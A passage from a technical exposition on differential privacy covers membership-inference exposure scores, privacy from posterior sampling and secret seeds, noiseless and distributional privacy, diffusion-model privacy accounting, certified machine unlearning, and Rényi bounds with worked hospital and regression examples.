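| Film review sentences, small BERT | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% |
| Film review sentences, last layer of BERT only | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet-100 pictures, ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% |

The influence-function version gave similar results. Dorseuil and colleagues report that their scores beat training loss in seven of the eight main settings, which exclude ImageNet-100. The improvement is clear in four of those seven. It is negligible for ridge regression and the small BERT model, and the energy dataset is so small that its top 1% contains only seven records.

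The weak result for ridge regression is surprising, because the theory fits that model best. One likely reason is that a linear model with few features and thousands of records leaves almost no record exposed to this attack, so the measured ranking is mostly noise. The score did much better at identifying the most exposed records. Its top 0.1% contained 36% of the 0.1% most exposed, while the top 0.1% ranked by training loss contained 6%.

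Using the whole network instead of the last layer made the results worse. On CIFAR-10, the top 1% of whole-network scores contained 15% of the most exposed records, compared with 26% for the last-layer Newton score, and the calculation took more than two hours per model instead of 30 seconds. It converged only with a large correction to the Hessian, which distorts the estimates.

The scores were also less successful at predicting which records were vulnerable to another attack, RMIA. Dorseuil and colleagues attribute this to RMIA measuring the effect of replacing the target record with another, while their scores estimate the effect of removing it.

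On ImageNet-100, training loss worked better than either score. Some of these models had memorised almost all their training data, with up to 99% accuracy on it, and the attack guessed correctly 83% of the time on average. The leverage score ranked records almost exactly as training loss did, so it added little information. The researchers had to approximate the Hessian because the last layer was large, which may have made the scores less accurate.

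## A distribution of parameters and a mechanism that releases a draw

A regression gives one set of coefficients for a dataset, but many analyses give a distribution of parameters. In Bayesian statistics this is the posterior. For neural networks it can be the seed distribution, which is the distribution of trained models over repeated runs on the same data, each with new random initial weights and data order.

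A rule that assigns a distribution to every dataset has the mathematical form of a mechanism, and Wang uses one symbol for both an algorithm's random output and the distribution of that output. But the rule protects people only if its user releases a draw from the distribution, made with random numbers that the observer cannot see.

### Two posteriors that differ by one record

Suppose an analyst has a measurement from each of 99 patients and wants to estimate the population average θ. The analyst models each measurement as θ plus normal noise with variance 1 and gives θ a standard normal prior. The posterior is then normal, with a mean equal to the sum of the measurements divided by 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

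Suppose 98 of the measurements sum to 12 and the last patient's is either 1 or −1. The posterior mean is 0.13 if it is 1 and 0.11 if it is −1, so changing this record by 2 moves the mean by 0.02, a fifth of the posterior standard deviation. The two posteriors are close by the usual measures, with a total variation distance of 0.08 and a KL divergence of 0.02.

Suppose an observer knows the model, the prior and the other 98 measurements, and thinks the patient's measurement is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the analyst publishes one draw from the posterior, the observer's best rule is to guess 1 when the draw is above 0.12 and −1 otherwise. This guess is right with probability Φ(0.01/0.1), or 54%. If the analyst publishes 100 independent draws, the observer can average them. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same gap of 0.02 is two standard deviations wide, and the best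 guess is right 84% of the time. If the analyst publishes the exact posterior mean, the observer can recover the patient's measurement by multiplying the mean by 100 and subtracting 12.

| Release | Best guess is right | Epsilon for this pair at delta = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 54% | 0.73 |
| 10 draws | 62% | 2.6 |
| 100 draws | 84% | 10 |
| 1,000 draws | 99.9% | 46 |
| Exact posterior mean | 100% | None finite |

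Every row has the same two posteriors. Their closeness limits what one draw can reveal, but it gives no protection when the analyst releases the posterior itself.

The epsilons in the table are per-instance losses. If every measurement must lie between −1 and 1, a measurement can change by at most 2, and the same epsilons hold under the replace-one relation for every dataset of 99 records. Without such a limit, no finite epsilon holds, because changing a measurement by 200 would move the posterior mean by 20 standard deviations. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* derives Rényi bounds for this model and several others.

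Analysts usually publish a posterior as a summary, such as a credible interval, a chart or a table of quantiles. Each of these is a fixed function of the data. The 95% interval here runs from −0.066 to 0.326, and its midpoint is the posterior mean. Rounding does not reliably hide the difference between the two means. To one decimal place, 0.13 and 0.11 both become 0.1, but in another dataset the means might be 0.16 and 0.14, which become 0.2 and 0.1. Under the add/remove relation, the width of the interval also shows whether a record is missing, because the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 with 99 records and about 0.1005 with 98.

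Bayesians often average a prediction over the whole posterior, and the exact average is again a fixed function of the data. A hospital could instead make one draw, store it and compute every prediction from it. By post-processing, any number of predictions would then reveal no more than the draw does, so the observer stays at 54% or below. If the hospital made a new draw for each prediction, 100 predictions could reveal as much as 100 draws.

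### Keeping the random numbers secret

A computer can make the draw by adding 0.1 times a standard normal random number to the posterior mean. A generator computes that number from a starting value, called the seed. If the random number is 0.7, the hospital publishes 0.20 when the last measurement is 1 and 0.18 when it is −1. An observer who knows the seed can rerun the generator, subtract 0.07 from the release and recover the posterior mean exactly.

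Publishing the seed therefore undoes the protection, because the seed becomes part of the release, and once it is fixed, the draw depends only on the data. Bailie notes that a statistical office can publish the complete details of its mechanism, including the distribution of the noise, as long as it withholds the random numbers it used.

Keeping the seed secret conflicts with the habit of publishing seeds so that others can reproduce a result. Secrecy isn't always enough, either. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an observer could try each one with both possible measurements and see which combination reproduces every digit of the release.

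Reusing a secret seed is also dangerous. A researcher may run the analysis twice with the same seed to isolate the effect of one record. If both results become public, anyone can subtract one from the other and cancel the noise. In the example, the results are 0.20 and 0.18, so someone who knows neither the seed nor the other measurements can still work out that the record changed by exactly 2. Such a comparison is useful for studying a record's influence, but it doesn't establish a value of epsilon.

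### What each source of randomness supports

Randomness can enter an analysis in several places, and only some of it hides anything from an observer.

| Source | What varies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added on purpose | The release | Differential privacy, if the noise is large enough for every pair of neighbouring datasets |
| Training seeds | The trained model | Differential privacy, if someone proves a bound for every pair and the seeds stay secret |
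| A posterior used only to express uncertainty | Nothing in the release | How well the data determine the parameters |
| Chance in other people's records | What the observer does not know | Privacy against observers who lack that knowledge |

Added noise is the easiest randomness to analyze because its designer chooses the distribution and can work out the worst case in advance. With training seeds, the spread in a model's parameters depends on the training process. Seeds can move the parameters far in most directions but hardly at all in the direction that a particular record moves them. Measuring the spread on one dataset therefore does not give an epsilon.

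The same limit applies to any distribution computed for one dataset alone. Suppose an analyst reports only that the posterior is normal with mean 0.13 and standard deviation 0.1. This report fits a rule that ignores the data and always draws from that distribution, which gives epsilon = 0. It also fits a rule that draws from that distribution for this dataset but publishes every other dataset in full, in which case no finite epsilon exists.

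### When the other records are unknown

The last source in the table is the most controversial. In the hospital example, the observer could work out the patient's measurement from the exact posterior mean because they knew the other 98. An observer who knew only the general distribution of those 98 would still be uncertain about the patient's measurement, even though the release has no noise.

Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2011), in *Noiseless Database Privacy*, built a definition on this idea. It applies to a deterministic function f, an assumed distribution of datasets D and a stated body of background knowledge. The function satisfies *noiseless privacy* if, for every record z, any two values a and a′ it could take, and every set S of outputs,

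Pr[f(D) ∈ S | z = a, background] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D) ∈ S | z = a′, background].

This definition resembles differential privacy, but all the randomness comes from records the observer does not know. The motivation was that some uses cannot tolerate noise, such as financial audits, where noisy answers could create inconsistencies that look like fraud. The proposal is to check whether the data alone give enough uncertainty before adding any noise.

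In one example, each person in a database holds a random bit, and the release states whether the number of 1s is odd. Noiseless privacy holds with epsilon = 0 because an observer who is missing even one other person's bit learns nothing about the target. Differential privacy fails for every finite epsilon because an observer who knows all the other bits can work out the target's bit for certain.

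The posterior mean degrades more gradually. Suppose the observer regards the unknown measurements as independent draws from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance 1. The table gives the chance of correctly guessing whether the last patient's measurement is 1 or −1.

| Other measurements the observer knows | Exact posterior mean | One posterior draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 98 | 54% | 53% |
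| 49 of 98 | 56% | 53% |
| 90 of 98 | 64% | 54% |
| 97 of 98 | 84% | 54% |
| 98 of 98 | 100% | 54% |

The 54% in the top row is no coincidence. If nobody knows the other measurements, chance gives the posterior mean a standard deviation of 0.099, and the posterior's own standard deviation is 0.1. The two are usually close in large samples from simple models, so they are easy to confuse. But as the observer learns more, the protection in the middle column disappears, while that in the right-hand column remains.

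#### Comparing with a dataset that lacks the record

Noiseless privacy conditions on the value of a person's record, so it treats facts about the population as leaks. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which an unknown quantity is either +1 or −1 and every record lies close to it. A study publishes whichever of the two values is nearer the average of the records. Anyone who sees the result can predict each person's record, so noiseless privacy fails, even though deleting one record would almost never change the result.

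Their alternative, *distributional differential privacy*, is closer to the causal reading and to a leave-one-out comparison. It requires that, for every distribution in a chosen class, some procedure that never sees the person's record could produce a distribution of outputs within epsilon and delta of the mechanism's. If the class contains all distributions, the definition is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy.

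A leave-one-out result can be enough to prove privacy under this definition. Bassily and colleagues show that if deleting any one record changes a deterministic function's output with probability less than delta, the function satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and that delta. The probability must stay below delta for every distribution in the class, whatever the record's value and the observer's background knowledge.

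Suppose the hospital that publishes whether its count of diagnosed patients exceeds 100 has 1,000 patients, and the observer believes that each has an independent 4% chance of the diagnosis. One patient's diagnosis affects the published answer only if exactly 100 of the others have the diagnosis, which has probability below 10^−15. The release is therefore extremely safe against this observer, although it has no finite epsilon under ordinary differential privacy. An observer who already knows that exactly 100 of the other patients have the diagnosis would learn the last patient's diagnosis.

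Bassily and colleagues prove that exact sums can also qualify when the records are independent and spread over a bounded interval. The delta shrinks exponentially in the number of records the observer does not know. Their result extends to records that share an unknown average.

#### Repeated releases and better-informed observers

Several exact answers can together reveal one person's data, even when an observer without background knowledge would learn very little from any one of them. Suppose the analyst publishes the posterior mean of the 99 measurements, 0.13, and then a new one, 0.1212, after the last patient withdraws. The first mean is the sum divided by 100, so the sum was 13. The second is the new sum divided by 99, so the new sum is 12. The observer can subtract to find that the patient's measurement is 1, without knowing anything about the other patients.

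Bhaskar and colleagues' theorem allows the epsilons and deltas of successive releases to be added only when enough of the data changes between releases. Their example is a yearly salary survey at a firm where 5% of employees leave and are replaced each year. About 95% of the records carry over, so the theorem requires each exact answer to be private against an observer who already knows 95% of the records.

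Later work has looked for weaker conditions. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) proves bounds for several noiseless releases in sequence. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) allows a mechanism to add randomness on top of the uncertainty in the data. Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, limit the dependence between answers by computing them on random subsamples and random parts of the database, so some of the protection again comes from secret random choices. In their examples, this method permits significantly more queries than differential privacy does at the same accuracy, epsilon and delta.

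Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, object to the approach more generally because an assumption about how data arise can be good enough for statistics and still be a bad assumption about what an attacker knows. In their example, each of n people has d features and a secret label, all independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. An analyst may ask for the sum, over all n people, of each person's label times a weighted sum of that person's features.

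Let n be 100 and d be 10,000, and suppose an attacker who knows one person's features uses them as the weights. That person contributes 10,000 or −10,000 to the answer, depending on the label. The other 99 people together contribute random variation with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The answer therefore reveals the label, even though the data follow the assumed distribution exactly. Noise scaled to the worst-case effect of a record, about 10,000, would help hide the label, but noise scaled to the average effect, about 100, would be too small.

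This objection is strong where outsiders can learn other people's records or choose the questions. It is weaker for a single average over millions of people, the kind of release Bassily and colleagues had in mind. They argue that an attacker would need unrealistically precise knowledge of millions of users to exploit such an average. But an attacker can gain knowledge after the release, when the data holder can no longer withdraw the result. Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to show that an analysis is accurate, but proving its privacy without those assumptions.

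### Images from a diffusion model

In some systems, the useful randomness comes from the output step rather than from training. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. At each step, a *denoiser* estimates the finished image, and the sampler moves towards that estimate and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise.

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) treats this sampler as the mechanism and the generated image as the release. An ordinary denoiser is a neural network, and nobody can work out how far one training image could move its estimates, so the paper replaces the network with a weighted average of the training images. Images that better match the current noisy picture get more weight, and each image's contribution is capped at a length C. With n training images, adding or removing one then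 moves the average by at most 2C/n.

Each step is now a Gaussian mechanism whose noise the sampler was going to add anyway. If μᵢ is the largest possible shift at step i divided by the standard deviation of the noise, the whole sequence is as revealing as a single Gaussian release with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

The posterior example used this rule to combine 100 draws with a shift of 0.2 each into a shift of 2. In the diffusion model, the final steps contribute the most to the privacy loss because they add the least noise.

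When the sampler's noise was the only source of privacy and every step used all the training data, one recognisable image had an epsilon of about 200, and at an epsilon of about 1 the output looked like noise. The researchers therefore chose a small random batch of training images for each output and used it only for the early steps. A network trained on public images then finished the picture without increasing epsilon. For 50,000 images generated from CIFAR-10, they certified a total epsilon of at most 11.4 at delta = 0.00001. The images' FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, was 27.1. The researchers list an earlier private method that reached an FID of 8.4 at epsilon = 10.

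The guarantee covers only the generated images. This denoiser consists of the training images, so releasing it would release the data. Showing users the sampler's random numbers would also remove the protection, for the same reason as in the hospital example. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for a neural denoiser trained on private data. Its sampler adds the same kind of noise, but the noise does not yield an epsilon without a limit on one training image's influence.

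### Deleting a record from a trained model

A leave-one-out distribution can also be a target to match when updating a trained model. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to delete a record after the hospital has trained a model on it. Retraining without the record would remove its influence entirely but might take too much computation. Research on *machine unlearning* looks for ways to update the model with less computation.

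*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Chuan Guo and colleagues, defines success by comparison with retraining. Let M be the training mechanism and U the deletion procedure, which may use the trained model, the data and the record z. The procedure achieves *certified removal* if, for every dataset D, every record z in it and every set S of models,

e^−ε ≤ Pr[U(M(D), D, z) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D∖z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

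Differential privacy compares M(D) with M(D∖z), while certified removal compares the updated model with M(D∖z). Retraining from scratch therefore achieves epsilon = 0 for certified removal, even if the original model had memorised every record. If M is already differentially private, the hospital can also meet the definition of certified removal without changing the model. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that making M differentially private often reduces accuracy too much.

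Exact removal from the posterior is easy. Without the last patient, the posterior mean is 12/99, or 0.1212, and the standard deviation is 0.1005. The hospital had published a draw of 0.20, which was 0.7 standard deviations above the old mean. Moving it to 0.7 new standard deviations above the new mean gives 0.1916. Applied to all possible draws, this procedure produces exactly the leave-one-out posterior, so epsilon is 0.

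But anyone who saw both numbers and knows the other 98 measurements can tell which value the hospital deleted. If it had been −1, the same published draw of 0.20 would have become 0.2117. Certified removal limits what someone can learn from the updated model alone, but not what they can learn by comparing it with a saved copy of the old one.

Most deletion procedures are only approximate. Randomness in these procedures has to hide only the error left after the update, not the record's whole effect. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how Guo and colleagues do this for linear models by adding random noise to the training objective.

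Despite the noise, an observer could detect the earlier regression record with x = 10 and an error of 5 in 90% of cases. Deleting it with the influence function removes only about half of its effect, so an observer can still tell the updated slope from a retrained one with 74% accuracy. After a Newton step, which is exact here, the accuracy is 50%. Without any noise, even the smallest remaining error would let an observer distinguish the two slopes, which is why *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) considers only randomised approximations.

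Sosnin and colleagues calculate a region, rather than a distribution, that contains every set of parameters that training could produce after any allowed change to the data. The region assigns no probabilities to the parameters, so it does not give an epsilon by itself. But if all the models in it make the same prediction for some input, no allowed change to the data can alter that prediction. They use this to bound the smooth sensitivity of a model's predictions, then add noise calibrated to that bound to the predictions.

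*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, argues that an auditor cannot check a deletion by comparing the updated model's parameters with those of a retrained model. Different batches of data can have almost the same average gradient, so training on two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same parameters, down to the last digit a computer stores. Different datasets can also lead to the same posterior, because any 99 measurements that add up to 13 give it a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

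A hospital that had deleted nothing could therefore identify a dataset without the patient's record and correctly state that training on it could have produced the current model, so nobody can verify a deletion from the parameters alone. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be a property of the procedure, and that the model's owner must provide evidence of having carried it out. This argument does not undermine the definition of certified removal, because that definition already covers what the procedure does on every dataset.

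## Privacy from sampling a Bayesian posterior

Publishing one draw from a posterior can satisfy differential privacy without added noise. Whether it does depends on how much one record can change the posterior, across all possible datasets.

### The privacy loss of one draw

Let p(z | θ) be the likelihood of a record z, meaning the probability or density that the model gives it when the parameters are θ. If the records are independent given θ, adding z to a dataset multiplies the posterior at each θ by p(z | θ), then divides by a constant so that the total probability stays 1. The privacy loss from publishing θ, comparing D with D∖z, is therefore

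L(θ) = ln p(z | θ) − ln p(z | D∖z).

The last term comes from the constant and is the log of the average likelihood of z over the posterior computed without z. It measures how well the other records predict z. If one record replaces another, the first term becomes the difference between their log-likelihoods, and the constant changes accordingly.

Suppose a hospital estimates the share θ of patients with a diagnosis, starting from a uniform prior. Among eight patients, three have the diagnosis, so the posterior predicts that a ninth has it with probability 0.4. If the ninth patient does have it, her privacy loss from a posterior draw θ is ln(θ/0.4). The loss cannot exceed ln 2.5, about 0.92, because θ is at most 1, but it has no lower limit. A draw of 0.04 gives −2.3, and a draw closer to 0 would be even stronger evidence that her record is missing from the data.

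### Bounded likelihoods and the exponential mechanism

*Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013), by Christos Dimitrakakis and colleagues, proposed answering queries with samples from the posterior and gave conditions on the prior or the likelihood under which those samples are private. *On the Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference* (2015) applies one of these results to Bayesian networks. If the log-likelihood changes by at most L times the distance between two records, the privacy loss is at most 2L times that distance. This gives an ordinary epsilon only if the distance between records is bounded.

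Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) proved a simpler version in *Privacy for Free*. If the log-likelihood of every possible record lies between −B and B for every θ, releasing one posterior draw is differentially private with epsilon = 4B and delta = 0 under the replace-one relation, whatever the prior. This is because replacing a record changes the log-likelihood at any θ and the log of the normalising constant by at most 2B each. Removing a record changes each by at most B, so epsilon is 2B for a leave-one-out pair.

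Sampling from the posterior is a case of the *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. The mechanism scores each possible output using the data and makes outputs with higher scores exponentially more likely. In posterior sampling, the score is the log-likelihood. An analyst can therefore get a smaller epsilon by multiplying the log-likelihood and the log-prior by ε/(4B) before sampling, which widens the posterior.

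Sampling from the posterior reduces accuracy. In large samples from a well-behaved model, an ordinary posterior draw has twice the variance of the best estimator, with half coming from chance in the data and half from the draw. After rescaling, the variance is 1 + 4B/ε times that of the best estimator. If B = 2, an unscaled draw has ε = 8, and reducing ε to 1 raises the variance to nine times the minimum. Collecting more data does not reduce this factor.

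The condition also excludes many standard models. With normally distributed measurements, the log-likelihood falls without limit as θ moves away from a record, so B is infinite unless the analyst restricts θ.

### An exact formula for the Rényi divergence

*On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, by Ruyu Zhou and Fang Liu, replaces these limits with an exact formula. For a leave-one-out pair, it gives

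with the record first: D_α = ln E[1/p(z | θ)] + 1/(α − 1) · ln E[p(z | θ)^(α−1)]

without it first: D_α = ln E₋[p(z | θ)] + 1/(α − 1) · ln E₋[p(z | θ)^−(α−1)].

E is an average over the posterior with the record, and E₋ is an average over the posterior without it. For the ninth patient, the divergence of order 2 is ln(2.5 · 5/11), or 0.13, when the posterior with her record is the first argument, and ln(0.4 · 3), or 0.18, when the posterior without it is first.

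The negative power in the second line gives great weight to parameters that make the record nearly impossible. For the ninth patient, the average is infinite at every order of 5 or more. If she is the only patient with the diagnosis, it is already infinite at order 2. In a large database where she is the only such patient, her epsilon is about 10.8 at delta = 0.00001, because a draw extremely close to 0 is far more likely without her. Because the average can be infinite, posterior sampling with this prior has no finite pure epsilon under add/remove.

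The analyst can solve this problem by choosing a prior that rules out extreme values. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio of two neighbouring datasets always lies in an interval of width Δ. Zhou and Liu show that the divergence at any order is greatest when the ratio takes only the two end values. Maximising over the probabilities of those values gives a bound for every order. The bound is ln((1 + cosh Δ)/2) at order 2 and rises towards Δ, the epsilon of pure differential privacy, as the order grows.

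For categorical data, restricting every category's probability to between η and 1 − η makes Δ equal to ln((1 − η)/η) under add/remove and twice that under replace-one.

| Smallest probability allowed, η | Pure epsilon, add/remove | Pure epsilon, replace-one | Rényi bound at order 2, replace-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.65 |

These guarantees hold for every dataset because the restriction is on the parameters. But an analyst who sets η to 0.1 cannot estimate the prevalence of a disease that affects 1% of patients. A larger dataset makes extreme draws rarer but doesn't lower the pure epsilon, because pure differential privacy must cover every possible draw.

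### Logistic regression

A log-likelihood ratio without limits can still give a useful guarantee if large values are rare enough. Zhou and Liu consider ratios that are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance s². If this holds for all neighbouring pairs, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αs²/2. This equals the divergence for Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/s on a quantity with sensitivity 1. (The paper treats the two as equivalent, but a mechanism can meet this Rényi bound and still be easier to attack than Gaussian noise.)

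Logistic regression with a normal prior meets the condition. Suppose every feature vector has length at most R and each coefficient has a prior standard deviation of τ. One record's log-likelihood then changes by at most R per unit of change in the coefficients. Whatever the data, the posterior is at least as concentrated as the prior in every direction. These two bounds give s = Rτ for adding or removing a record.

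| Change to the dataset | Rényi bound | Epsilon, R = 1 and τ = 1 | Epsilon, R = 1 and τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a record | αR²τ²/2 | 5.3 | 0.48 |
| Change only a record's label | αR²τ²/2 | 5.3 | 0.48 |
| Replace the features | 2αR²τ² | 11.6 | 0.98 |

The epsilons come from Mironov's conversion at delta = 0.00001. For a changed label, the bound is a quarter of one that Joseph Geumlek and colleagues published in 2017. It is smaller because two records with the same features and different labels share most of their log-likelihood, and the shared part cancels.

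None of these bounds improves with more data. In the worst case, the coefficients are so large that the model is almost certain of every label, and the data then make the posterior almost no more concentrated than the prior. A small epsilon therefore requires a narrow prior, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

### Adding and removing a record in a normal model

Estimating an average from 99 patients' measurements shows how much the direction of the comparison can matter. As before, the measurements have noise variance 1 and the average has a standard normal prior. Zhou and Liu's formulas depend on ω, which is the number of records plus the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so here ω = 99 + 1 = 100. The posterior has a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

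Let k be the distance between a patient's measurement and the posterior mean, in noise standard deviations. With the record first, the divergence of order 2 is

−½ ln(1 − 1/100) − ½ ln(1 + 1/100) + (k²/2) · (1/0.99 − 1/1.01) ≈ 0.00005 + 0.01k².

Removing a patient whose measurement is exactly 0.13 leaves the posterior mean unchanged but still gives a privacy loss of 0.00005, because the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to about 0.1005. Removing a patient whose measurement is three noise standard deviations from 0.13 gives a loss of 0.09, and almost all of it comes from the shift in the mean.

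The reverse comparison gives a similar result at order 2, but not at high orders. The table shows both for the patient three standard deviations away.

| Order α | With the record first | Without it first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 99 | 2.3 | 450 |
| 100 or more | At most 4.6 | Infinite |

The posterior without the record is wider, so a draw far enough from the mean can be arbitrarily more likely without the record than with it. At orders of 100 or more, these rare draws make the average infinite. Both results hold for any patient measurement, even 0.13, so posterior sampling here does not satisfy pure differential privacy under add/remove.

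The orders at which the divergence is infinite do little to weaken an (ε, δ) guarantee, because it can be derived from the lower orders. At the best order, about 15, the per-instance loss for this patient is at most about 1.6 for δ = 0.00001.

### Which conditions hold for every dataset

The figure of 1.6 is for one patient among 99, and some conditions in these theorems exclude datasets in which the same patient would be more exposed.

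| Model and neighbour rule | Condition | Does it cover every allowed dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical, either rule | The prior allows no probability below η | Yes |
| Logistic regression, either rule | Every feature vector has length at most R | Yes |
| Normal average, replace-one | All measurements lie in a fixed interval | Yes, for a given number of records |
| Normal average, add/remove | All measurements lie within k* noise standard deviations of the posterior mean | Only with further limits |
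| Linear regression, add/remove | All residuals are at most k* noise standard deviations | Not without a limit on the number of records |

A hospital can limit each measurement by clipping, which moves any value outside the limit to the nearest allowed value. The distance from the posterior mean is harder to limit because it depends on everyone's data. For the normal average, Zhou and Liu limit this distance in every dataset by requiring the prior mean and all the measurements to lie in one fixed interval.

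The number of records is a separate problem, because an add/remove guarantee must also cover a dataset with one patient. In the example, ω would then be 2, and the divergence would be finite only for orders below 2. At delta = 0.00001, a patient whose measurement is 1 has an epsilon of about 0.36 if she is one of the 99 patients and about 12.5 if she is the only patient. Under replace-one, the earlier epsilon of 0.73 holds for every dataset of 99 measurements between −1 and 1.

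Linear regression has both problems. When the posterior without the record is the first argument, the divergence is infinite at every order above 1/h, where h is the record's leverage, so a record with leverage 0.5 has no finite divergence above order 2. Bounding the features and outcomes doesn't bound the residuals, because the fitted coefficients can grow with the number of records. Zhou and Liu also give a bound for replacing a record's features, but it requires the noise variance to be more than 4τ²R². This bound contains a term that grows with the square of the number of records, which they attribute to loose steps in the proof.

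### The loss for one person in a ridge regression

For linear regression, Wang instead calculates the per-instance loss. The posterior is normal and centred on the ridge coefficients, with covariance (G + λI)⁻¹/γ. The parameter γ sets how narrow it is, and γ = 1 is the ordinary posterior when the noise variance is 1. Let h be a record's leverage, calculated with the ridge penalty, let e₋ be its leave-one-out error, and let m = h/(1 − h). In slightly simplified form, the bound is

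ε(D, z) ≤ ½ ln(1 + m) + ½γh·e₋² + m·ln(2/δ) + |e₋|·√(2γm·ln(2/δ)).

(Wang prints the bound with half of ln(2/δ) in the last two terms, which appears to be a slip. For a record that shifts the posterior by one standard deviation and barely changes its width, the printed version gives 4.0 at delta = 0.00001, but the exact value is 4.4.)

The terms with e₋ measure how far the record shifts the posterior. The other two terms measure how much the record narrows it, and they depend only on leverage, so they remain even if the model predicts the record perfectly.

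This changes which records are most exposed. In the earlier slope example, the analyst added noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the analyst instead publishes a posterior draw, with noise variance 1 and no ridge penalty.

| Feature x | Leave-one-out error | Leverage | Best guess is right, fixed noise | Best guess is right, posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 52% | 52% |
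| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 52% | 90% |

Including the record with x = 100 barely moves the fitted slope, but it shrinks the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01. A draw very close to the fitted slope is therefore strong evidence that the record is in the dataset.

Per-instance privacy losses are small for typical records in a large, varied dataset. In Wang's simulation, the average loss from posterior sampling was several orders of magnitude below the epsilon that the bounded-likelihood theorem gives for the same procedure.

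### Why plain sampling cannot be both private and efficient

An estimator is asymptotically efficient if its variance approaches the lowest achievable level as the dataset grows. With noise variance 1, a posterior draw has about 1 + 1/γ times the variance of the ridge coefficients, so it is efficient only if γ grows with the number of records n. The penalty λ must also grow more slowly than √n, or it biases the coefficients too much.

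Both requirements conflict with a fixed epsilon. If features and outcomes have size at most 1, the worst leave-one-out error is of order √(n/λ), and the worst shift in the posterior, measured in standard deviations, is of order √(nγ)/λ. Keeping that shift constant as γ grows would require λ to grow faster than √n.

Suppose 10,000 records all have the same small feature value √(λ/n) and an outcome of 1, and someone adds a record with x = −1 and y = 1. With λ = 100 and γ = 1, the posterior shifts by 0.42 standard deviations. With the more accurate settings λ = 10 and γ = 10, it shifts by about 12 standard deviations, which an observer would almost certainly notice. If half of the 10,000 records instead had x = 1 and half had x = −1, adding a record with x = 1 and an error of 1 would shift the posterior by only 0.03 standard deviations under the more accurate settings.

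Wang's analysis still improves on the bounded-likelihood theorem. With γ = 1 and λ around √n, the older theorem gives a pure epsilon of order √n, even after restricting the coefficients to the smallest region that contains every possible ridge solution. Wang obtains an epsilon of order ln(1/δ), which does not grow with n.

### AdaOPS

Wang's algorithm AdaOPS avoids the conflict by checking privately whether the data are close to the bad case. The per-instance bound shows what to check. Leverage and prediction errors can be large only if the records hardly vary in some direction, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix G measures the variation in that direction. The algorithm has three steps:

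1. It calculates the smallest eigenvalue and adds Gaussian noise. If every feature vector has length at most 1, one record changes the eigenvalue by at most 1.
2. It compares a cautious version of the noisy value with a target of n/(dκ), where d is the number of features and the analyst chooses κ in advance. If the value falls short, the ridge penalty makes up the difference. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.
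3. It draws one set of coefficients from the posterior, with γ set from n, d, κ, epsilon and delta.

After the second step, the eigenvalue plus the penalty almost certainly reaches the target for any dataset. Every possible record then has leverage of at most about dκ/n and an error of at most about 1 + √(dκ). The shift is therefore small enough for γ to grow in proportion to n without raising epsilon. The per-instance bound holds for everyone in every dataset, but the noisy eigenvalue uses part of the privacy budget.

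If the data vary enough in every direction, AdaOPS usually adds no penalty, and its variance exceeds the efficient level by a fraction of order 1/(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. If they don't, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the penalty biases the coefficients. Unlike the propose-test-release method for regression, AdaOPS runs in polynomial time.

Wang's pseudocode needs some corrections before it is implemented. It sets the penalty to the minimum of zero and the shortfall, but it should be the maximum. The noise on the eigenvalue is also slightly too small because it lacks a factor of √2. Finally, the algorithm uses the exact number of records, so that number must be public or the privacy analysis must account for it.

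### When the sampler is only approximate

For most models, analysts cannot draw from the posterior exactly, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC takes repeated random steps through possible parameter values, and the distribution of those values gradually approaches the posterior. In *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) work out how the remaining difference between the two distributions affects privacy.

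Suppose an exact draw from the posterior is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and the sampler's output distribution is within total variation distance β of the posterior for every dataset. Replacing the sampler with the posterior on D changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most β. Replacing the posterior with the sampler on D′ changes it by at most another β, which the privacy inequality multiplies by e^ε. The sampler is therefore (ε, δ + (e^ε + 1)β)-differentially private.

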